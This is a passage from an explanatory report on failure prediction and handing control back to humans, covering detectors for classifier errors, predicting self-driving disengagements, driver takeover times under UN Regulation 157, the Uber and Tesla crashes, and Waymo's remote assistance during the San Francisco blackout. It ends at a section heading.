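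An alternative is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works only when its training examples resemble the inputs that appear in use, a condition they consider unrealistic in many applications. The condition is more realistic for a documented weakness, because the developers have examples of the inputs they want to flag.

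Faulty tests may explain part of these detectors' poor record. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included one of the training classes. A detector that correctly treated this class as familiar lost points. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. The paper nevertheless presents its finding as complementary to the objection of Li and colleagues, and reports a similar gap between an oracle and detectors without labeled examples. Cleaner benchmarks will therefore make scores fairer without supplying features that a network never learned.

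### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A handback should depend on whether the system is about to fail, and an unfamiliar input is at most a hint of that. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared novelty detectors with other confidence scores by how well they predict failure. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, scores them by the area under the risk-coverage curve. The inputs range from ordinary test images to corrupted ones, new subtypes of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes.

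None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baseline across this range. The table shows this for one network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. It gives the area under the curve as an average error rate on answered images, so lower is better. The maximum logit, like the energy score, keeps the overall level of the raw scores.

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
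|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, similar photographs | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

On new subtypes, the Mahalanobis distance gave more than twice the baseline's error rate. The novelty scores did better than the baseline only on new classes, and only slightly. Jaeger and colleagues report that across their datasets these methods were best mainly on far shifts, where the images had little in common with the task.

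They also found that rounding had been putting the baseline at a disadvantage. Computers usually store softmax scores with 32-bit precision, which rounds many high scores to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. With 64-bit precision, the baseline's AUROC for finding errors rose from 0.86 to 0.95 on one network. Rounding may explain why new detectors beat the baseline in some earlier comparisons.

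Novelty detectors are least useful when a weakness lies inside the training distribution. The chest X-rays without drains, on which the classifier so often missed a collapsed lung, came from the same collection as the other X-rays, so a perfect novelty detector would accept all of them. In Garov and Chaudhuri's terms, there is no gap for the detector to use. Novelty detection can still help where a weakness is also unfamiliar, such as when a car meets fog after training only in clear weather. Even then, engineers try to build networks that respond the same way in fog as in sunshine, and the better they succeed, the harder it is to detect the fog from the network's output.

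Developers who have examples of a known failure regime can take a more direct approach and train a classifier to recognize it, much as Li and colleagues trained their oracle. Benchmarks deliberately exclude this approach. Zhang and colleagues require that the outliers used in training share no categories with those in the test, because otherwise the task becomes ordinary classification, which they consider trivial and unrealistic. Ordinary classification is realistic when the failure regime is already known, and the weak results on materials suggest that it may not be trivial.

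### Finding the direction of a model's errors

A developer who does not know how to describe the regime can start from the errors themselves. The method takes four steps:

1. Run the finished model on labeled inputs that played no part in its training.
2. Save the features of each input and note whether the model's answer was right.
3. Find a direction in the space of features along which the errors lie on one side and the correct answers on the other.
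4. Measure how far each new input lies along that direction, and flag it if the value exceeds a threshold.

The simplest such direction runs from the average of the correct answers to the average of the errors. Suppose each input has only two features, the correct answers average (4, 1) and the errors average (1, 5). The difference is (−3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8). To score an input, the system multiplies each feature by the matching weight in this direction and adds the results. The average correct answer scores −1.6 and the average error 3.4, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.9. A new input with features (2, 4) scores −1.2 + 3.2 = 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the system flags it. In practice, inputs have hundreds or thousands of features, and developers usually fit the weights with a standard classifier such as logistic regression.

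The same direction can help developers find new failure regimes, a task known as error-slice discovery. They sort the inputs by score and look at the highest ones. If most of these show a low sun, the developers have found a failure regime they can name, test and perhaps fix. If the inputs have nothing visible in common, the direction may still be useful for flagging, but nobody can tell the receiver what is wrong.

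Learned error predictors do not always beat simple confidence. The FD-Shifts comparison included ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict the probability the classifier gives the true class, which is low when the classifier is wrong. On biomedical images, ConfidNet cut the average error rate from 1.0% to 0.5% on ordinary test data and from 14.3% to 13.2% after a shift. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it raised the rate from 6.2% to 14.3%. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that it failed to generalize to more complex data.

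Mi and colleagues found a clearer benefit with a predictor trained on language models' recorded errors on figurative language. For several of the larger models, predictors that used only the model's overall confidence in the input often failed to identify a single error on idioms and metaphors. Predictors that used the pattern of surprisal and related measures across the sentence found errors in many of these cases. Telling the predictor where the idiom was in the sentence also helped for larger models. A developer's description of a regime can provide this sort of information, but in these tests people had marked the idioms in advance, and a deployed system would have to find them itself.

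### Predicting when a car will need its driver

Cars pose a harder problem than classifiers because the warning has to come before the failure. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to warn of failures up to two seconds ahead. They used about 150,000 video sequences from a car in Switzerland, along with the car's speed and steering angle.

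They split the data into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part to predict a human driver's speed and steering from camera images, trained the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The failure predictor needs separate data because a model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data, so a predictor trained on the same data would underestimate how often the model fails.

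A failure here means that the driving model's steering or speed differs too much from the human driver's. The strictest definition counts a difference of at least 5 degrees or 2 km/h, and the loosest counts one of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h. The system checks four times a second, and the predictor learns to flag a scene if a failure occurs at the current moment or at any of the next eight checks. Many of these failures were not dangerous. The driving model had no information about the route, so at an intersection it could fail by predicting that the driver would go straight when the driver turned. Other failures occurred in sharp corners, in congested traffic and near many pedestrians.

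Hecker and colleagues then compared an imagined car that hands the most hazardous scenes to its driver with one that hands over at regular intervals for the same total time. When the person drove 25% of the time, the predictor improved safety over the regular schedule by 19% under the strictest definition and by 154% under the loosest. It also did better than a general measure of the network's uncertainty. However, the comparison used recorded drives, and the simulated driver took over without delay or mistakes.

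Later studies used actual disengagements, moments when an automated car's system switched off or its safety driver took over. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues collected three months of data from BMW research vehicles for *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020). They trained a predictor on up to ten seconds of driving before each disengagement. It used only the car's state data and the number of objects the car had detected, so it needed no access to the driving software. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

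*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), a second study from that year, added camera images. One network learned to recognize difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance. Another used the car's state data to detect sudden braking or swerving just before a disengagement. The system averaged the two estimates. On 14 hours of automated driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 20%. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a third version, which uses the car's planned path and was trained on more than 2,600 disengagements over six months. It performed more than 3% better than earlier predictors that used similarly simple data.

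Seven seconds of warning is much better than the last-moment alerts in the Tesla crashes, but a false-positive rate of 20% is a serious problem. Suppose a driver has to take over once an hour and the predictor checks the road every ten seconds. Of the 360 checks in an hour, 359 come when nothing is about to go wrong, so the driver would get about 72 false alarms for each real disengagement. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but some warnings would come later or not at all.

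The labels are also imperfect. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a Technical University of Munich article about the second study, mentions around 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene. The car requested some of these interventions, but others were the driver's own decision, and in those cases nobody knows whether the car would have coped. The predictor therefore learns partly when a cautious test driver gets nervous and takes over, which may be reasonable but is not quite the same as learning when the car would fail.

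### Robots with and without a record of failures

Researchers can safely make robot arms fail many times, especially in simulation. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In a simulator, the model completed 57 of 100 tasks under normal conditions, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

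They trained a probe on the model's internal activations to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. On failed attempts with the covered image, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler score based only on the difference between the averages, as in the two-feature example above, reached 0.654 on the same layer. A third method, which required no failure data, changed the image slightly several times and measured how much the planned movements varied. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

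Despite its high score, the probe was not practical. With a threshold based on normal runs, it issued an average of 3.32 warnings per normal attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often failed under normal conditions too. When the team shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. The tests also reused the tasks and starting positions from the training runs, so even the score of 0.972 does not show that the probe would work on a new task. A change of color caused no failures, which shows that an unusual image can be harmless.

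Mahato and Ren describe other monitors that differ in the data they need. FAIL-Detect measures uncertainty and needs no examples of failure, so it suits a new robot that has hardly failed yet. SAFE, like Mahato and Ren's own probe, trains a detector on the robot model's features, and its developers tested whether the detector also works on unseen tasks. Another approach is to ask a separate model that understands images and text whether the robot has succeeded. This may need no new training data, but the check may come too late to prevent a failure.

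### What a software update does to the predictor

The BMW system has the same limit as the monitors described earlier. TUM acknowledges that the system can predict a failure only if similar situations have occurred before. In the robot experiment, the predictor's performance dropped from 0.972 to 0.689 when the cause of the failures changed but the robot and its tasks stayed the same.

A software update can also make a predictor less accurate by changing which inputs fail. Suppose that a system fails on 100 recorded inputs and the predictor flags 80 of them. An update then fixes 60 of the 100, regardless of whether the predictor flags them, but introduces 40 failures of a new kind that the predictor does not flag. The system now fails on 80 inputs, of which the predictor flags 32, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 40%. Its other 48 flags are now false alarms, because they are on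 inputs that the update fixed. Developers who looked only at the number of flags would see no change, since it is still 80.

Developers can measure this effect before they release an update. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 novelty detectors on 56 networks that share the same architecture but were trained differently. A company could use the same design to test its error predictor on successive versions of its own system, and retrain the predictor whenever its detection rate drops.

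How easily a company can retrain a failure predictor depends on how it defines a failure. Hecker and colleagues define failures by comparing the driving model's choices with what the human driver did. A company can therefore run a new version of the model on old recordings and have a program identify its failures, including new kinds, without any new driving. However, many of these failures are only differences in driving style or route.

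Disengagements are more relevant, but each one reflects the software that was running at the time. A newer version might have braked earlier and never reached the point where the driver stepped in. A recording can't show whether it would have, so the company has to simulate the situation or test on the road again. A large fleet helps because, as TUM notes, central storage lets every car learn from the data of all the others. Even so, the predictor has the fewest relevant examples just after an update, when the developers also know least about how the new version fails.

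## Takeover requests from cars to their drivers

A *takeover request* is a car's signal that its driver must resume control. Predicting that the car will soon need its driver is only part of handing back control, because the driver may be reading e-mail when the request comes, and the car keeps moving while they work out what is happening. Researchers have timed thousands of people responding to takeover requests, mostly in driving simulators, so there is good evidence on how drivers cope.

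### Driving levels and the list of known limits

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation in all conditions). The table shows the three that matter most for handbacks, as described by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*.

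| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who steps in at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver, with little notice |
| 3 | The system | The system | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system, within its stated conditions |

Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, so its drivers are supposed to watch the road all the time. United Nations rules for driver assistance also leave responsibility with the driver. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but has to remain ready to respond. A Level 4 system does not rely on a driver, so a robotaxi can travel with nobody behind the wheel, although it may ask remote staff for help.

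An automated driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, which may include the type of road, the speed and the weather. The domain is a written list of known limits, but it isn't quite a record of failures. Developers set the limits in advance and may set them cautiously, so a car might still drive well outside them. It can also fail within them in ways that nobody has written down.

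A car cannot always recognize when it has reached a documented limit. It can find the end of an approved stretch of motorway by comparing its position with a map, but there is no clear point at which rain becomes too heavy. McDonald and colleagues describe a car that follows the lane markings incorrectly and cannot detect the mistake because of the limits of its sensors. The car issues no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the problem without help.

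### A Level 3 handback, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for a Level 3 handback. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation.

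A handback under these rules has four steps:

1. The system detects a situation that it has to hand over. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance, so the approval documents contain something close to a list of known failure regimes. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.
2. The car issues a *transition demand*, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The car keeps driving, but its built-in screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
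3. Within 4 seconds, the warning escalates. From then on it must include a signal that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
4. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a *minimum risk maneuver*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first warning. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop in the safest place it can reach. A severe fault can trigger this maneuver immediately.

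The car should normally decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² during the final maneuver. If the driver never responds, the car travels speed × time while waiting, then speed² / (2 × 4 m/s²) while braking at that rate. The figures in the table are for a car that holds its speed for the full 10 seconds, although the regulation lets it slow down earlier.

| Distance traveled | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
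|---|---|---|
| First 4 seconds, before the warning has to escalate | 67 m | 144 m |
| Full 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from first warning to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the approved motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, this means making the request more than half a kilometer ahead.

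Unplanned events are harder because no rule can guarantee that the car will detect them 10 seconds ahead. The car must issue a request as soon as it detects one. If a car traveling at 130 km/h detects a stationary truck 200 meters away, it would reach the truck in 5.5 seconds at that speed. It needs 163 meters to stop at the gentle rate, so it can wait only about one second for the driver.

Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to handle emergencies itself. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. When gentler braking can't prevent a collision, it must carry out an emergency maneuver, with full braking if necessary. It may not switch itself off because the situation has become difficult. A driver has several seconds to take over from a car that can't cope with roadworks, but the car may not rely on the driver to avoid an imminent collision.

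The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available to take over, because an unavailable driver is a reason to end automated driving even when the car is working perfectly. It may treat the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed this in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

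### How long drivers take

*Takeover time* is the time a driver needs to resume control after a takeover request. Researchers often measure it until the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. To avoid a crash, the driver has to resume control and then complete the necessary maneuver within the time budget.

A 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at 120 km/h. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, give the average takeover times as 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Drivers responded more slowly with the longer budget but still had 4.1 seconds left to maneuver, compared with 2.9 seconds with the shorter one. Many later experiments adopted 7 seconds as a standard,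 although Gold and colleagues found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with that budget.

The largest collection of such measurements is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each describes a group of drivers, so individual times varied even more. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

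Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table shows the average difference in takeover time for several of these comparisons.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
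| Visual task without a device in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, and suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

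Several of these conditions can occur together. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model in which each condition multiplies the average takeover time. Their baseline is an urgent situation at Level 3, with an audible request and a driver who is looking at something else, and it takes 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by e^0.231, or 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by e^0.182, or 1.20. A driver with a phone in hand on a busy road would therefore need an average of

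2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds.

The effect of practice suggests that drivers' first responses on the road could be slower than the published averages. In most of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many had already practiced taking over, while a car owner might go months without a request.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a small number take much longer. A time budget has to be long enough for these slow drivers too, and the average takeover time doesn't show how long they need.

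In a hypothetical group of drivers, the mean takeover time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. If the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve, a common model for skewed data, about 41% of the drivers need longer than the mean, about 2% need more than 7 seconds, and one in 370 needs more than 10 seconds. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.4% beyond 7 seconds, so ignoring the skew would underestimate the share of drivers who exceed a 7-second budget by a factor of about five. Drivers who respond in time would still have to steer around the obstacle.

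In real data, there are also drivers who never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that the published means exclude these drivers and are therefore too low. Crashes may come from extreme cases that an experiment of ordinary size would not include, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish which time budget is safe. They did find a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers.

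Another difficulty is that nearly all of these drivers were in simulators, with only 5 of the 129 studies using a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second average with an average of 1.14 seconds, which they calculate from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Simulators may exaggerate takeover times because drivers who can't get hurt have less reason to hurry. But the manufacturers' cases probably involved test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for showing what makes drivers slower than for measuring exact times.

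### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing why the car requested a takeover. McDonald and colleagues describe a takeover as several processes that run in parallel. The driver moves their hands and feet to the controls, looks at the road and scans it, and decides what to do. Any of these may finish last. A driver with empty hands may reach the wheel long before noticing the car in the next lane. If the driver is eating, they may choose a response before finding somewhere to put the food.

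In the simulator experiments described in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, drivers taking over from automation showed the reactions needed to understand the traffic up to 5 seconds later than manual drivers in the same situation. At 130 km/h, a car travels 181 meters in that time. The delays were clearest in distracted drivers, but those who had been monitoring the road also reacted later than manual drivers.

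A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers respond fastest in urgent situations, and that several studies found these responses hazardous, with violent braking or steering. A company that trained its drivers or designed its alarms only to reduce takeover time might get responses that are faster but wrong.

Regulation 157 partly addresses this problem. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head toward the driving task. They can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel. A camera can verify where drivers are looking but not whether they have noticed the stopped truck.

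### Warnings that come too early

If drivers need time to understand the road, the obvious answer is to warn them earlier. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps only up to a point. They split the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input. The *takeover buffer* is the time left after that input for the driver to avoid the hazard and settle into driving. In ten studies that recommended a time budget and reported takeover times, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended budget came after the first input.

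The review proposes that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak, and then slowly get worse. With a very short budget, drivers overreact or crash. Drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may treat it as a false alarm, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond.

The curve is a hypothesis that Liang and colleagues drew from the literature, and they call for experiments to measure it. Their "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, so the decline mostly reflects annoyance and wasted time. The evidence on the best time budget is mixed. In one study, researchers tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, but in another, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also matters. In a third study, researchers judged 7 seconds too long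 at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

These differences are the main argument for an *adaptive time budget*, in which the car estimates how long the particular driver will need and times its request accordingly. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) presents a rule for this, developed from a simulator experiment. Each of the 57 drivers took control nine times at 100 km/h, with 7 seconds to avoid a collision scene ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of the memory tasks that drivers did while the car drove itself.

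Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, though, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Takeovers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds had the best results, both in how smoothly people drove and in how satisfied they were. From the drivers' preferences, the team derived this rule:

- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, add a buffer of 6.35 seconds.
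- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

A driver predicted to need 2 seconds would get a budget of 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 5 would get 10.30. Compared with what the drivers had said they wanted, these budgets had an average error 13% smaller than a fixed 7 seconds. The budget drops awkwardly from 9.35 seconds to 8.40 when the predicted time rises from 3.0 seconds to 3.1.

A more serious limitation is that every driver had the same 7 seconds, so the buffer was whatever remained after they responded. A buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. These drivers may have done well because they were alert or skilled, or because the situation was easy, so giving a slow driver the same buffer might not produce the same result. The experiment also couldn't test whether very early warnings do harm, since no buffer could exceed 7 seconds. None of the participants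 drove with an adaptive budget.

An adaptive system would also need to predict the driver's takeover time well before it issues the request. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* found that its models predicted drivers' performance best from measurements taken over the 9 to 14 seconds before a request. The most useful signals were changes in the skin's electrical conductance, followed by heart rate. These signals are easy to record in a laboratory, but a car would need to collect them in a way that drivers would accept.

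Even a perfect prediction of the driver would not help the car detect problems from farther away. At 100 km/h, a 10.3-second budget requires the car to recognize the problem 286 meters ahead. The BMW failure predictors described earlier predicted failures about seven seconds ahead and already produced many false alarms. Liang and colleagues accept that their rule is mainly for situations that are not urgent. If another car suddenly cuts in, the system has to act immediately, regardless of the driver's preference.

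Researchers and regulators have not agreed on a single length of time that is enough for a driver to take over. An NHTSA presentation on Level 3 automation states the goal that a driver should never have to make a time-critical response, then raises the questions of what transition window is sufficient and what happens when that expectation fails.

### Requests that came too late

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to monitor it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report:

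- The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then repeatedly changed its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it was worried about false alarms. The system did not warn the operator when this delay began.
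- The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 4 meters away.

No driver could have responded to a warning that late. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, even the fastest group took an average of 0.69 seconds to begin responding. A warning at first detection would have given the driver 5.6 seconds, which is short for a distracted person but might have been enough to brake.

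The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This failure regime would have been easy to describe and test before the car went on public roads. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

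NHTSA found a similar lack of warning in crashes involving Autopilot, an older Level 2 system from Tesla. In 2022, the agency reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In most of the crashes, a collision warning also came immediately before impact. Available video showed that drivers could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

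Those drivers were responsible for watching the road, and 8 seconds should have been enough for an attentive person to slow down, so Autopilot's design may not have been the only cause of the crashes. But its late exit shows that a disengagement is not necessarily a useful handback, because the system formally returned control when there was almost nothing left for the driver to do.

The two cases failed at different stages. Uber's car had several seconds of data on a person in the road but did not interpret it correctly. In the Tesla crashes, the drivers could see the hazard but did not act in time, and the car gave up control too late for even an attentive driver to prevent the crash. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must keep control and brake in such an emergency.

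### Mercedes and BMW drop Level 3

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems on their flagship sedans, the S-Class and the 7 Series. The Mercedes system gave drivers 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. Neither company offers Level 3 on the updated 2026 models. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade publication Autohaus, describes this as a departure from Level 3 for now, while driver-assistance systems take on more tasks and robotaxis spread.

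The reasons given for the withdrawals are mainly commercial and practical. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW cited weak demand and is continuing development. The Ukrainian news site Auto24 reported in *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026) that Mercedes found the technology too limited for real conditions. German press reports on the S-Class also mentioned high costs.

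Regulation 157 helps explain why the product was hard to sell. A manufacturer has to pay for sensors that can handle emergencies without the driver, for continuous monitoring of the driver, and for a system that can stop the car safely. The owner can use all this only on certain roads in suitable weather, and still has to stay awake. None of the stated reasons for the withdrawals concerns crashes during handbacks, so the withdrawals are not evidence that Level 3 handbacks are unsafe.

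Mercedes now plans to focus on improving its Level 2 assistance while it prepares fully autonomous cars, which it does not expect before 2030. In the meantime, drivers of its new cars have to watch the road and notice for themselves when the system is starting to fail, without a guaranteed 10-second warning.

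## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi has no human driver to ask for help, so it sends requests to remote staff. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs *remote assistance* agents to answer them. A few dozen agents serve thousands of cars. This works unless too many cars need help at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

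### How a car asks

Waymo (2024) likens remote assistance to phoning a friend. An exchange has three steps:

1. The car meets a situation that its software finds ambiguous and sends an agent a specific question.
2. The agent answers.
3. The car compares the answer with its own sensor data, and uses or rejects it.

The car stays in control throughout. It keeps processing sensor data while it waits, so the problem may go away before the answer arrives. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

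Agents do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and a US center, and 0.25 seconds if the agent is abroad. The connection is fast enough that any long wait comes from a shortage of free agents.

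In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argues that what the car does while it waits for remote staff affects its automation level. If it keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop, it belongs at Level 4. If it simply pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably Level 3, because it then depends on a person much as a Level 3 car depends on its driver.

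Outsiders can't tell how heavily the cars depend on this help. A 2026 report from Senator Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where vehicles stop and take turns, but the cars sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

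The sequence below combines a Waymo (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, with city records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

- **12:00 p.m.** The first signals go dark. For several hours, the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it.
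- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level. Answers slow down, and some cars stand still at dark intersections while they wait.
- **5:28 p.m.** City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that is blocking an ambulance. They call again at 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.
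- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service and tries to get the cars parked or back to their depots.
- **6 to 8 p.m.** The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day.

Waymo at first treated the number of stopped cars as confidential, then released it at the end of January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

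The 1,593 stops include some away from dark signals, where ordinary congestion held cars up. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so at least three quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. But a car that waits at an intersection blocks the vehicles behind it, so the fairly small share of crossings that failed was enough to cause jams.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

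Waymo described the blackout to the regulator as a "novel challenge" and argued that its cars had recognized the dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, partly agreed. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith considers the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He speculates that Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order.

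The critics have the better argument about novelty. The cars ran into a documented problem and asked for help, as Waymo had designed them to. Waymo knew how many cars it had in the city and how often they asked for confirmation at dark signals, so it could have estimated how many requests a large blackout would produce.

### Why the requests pile up

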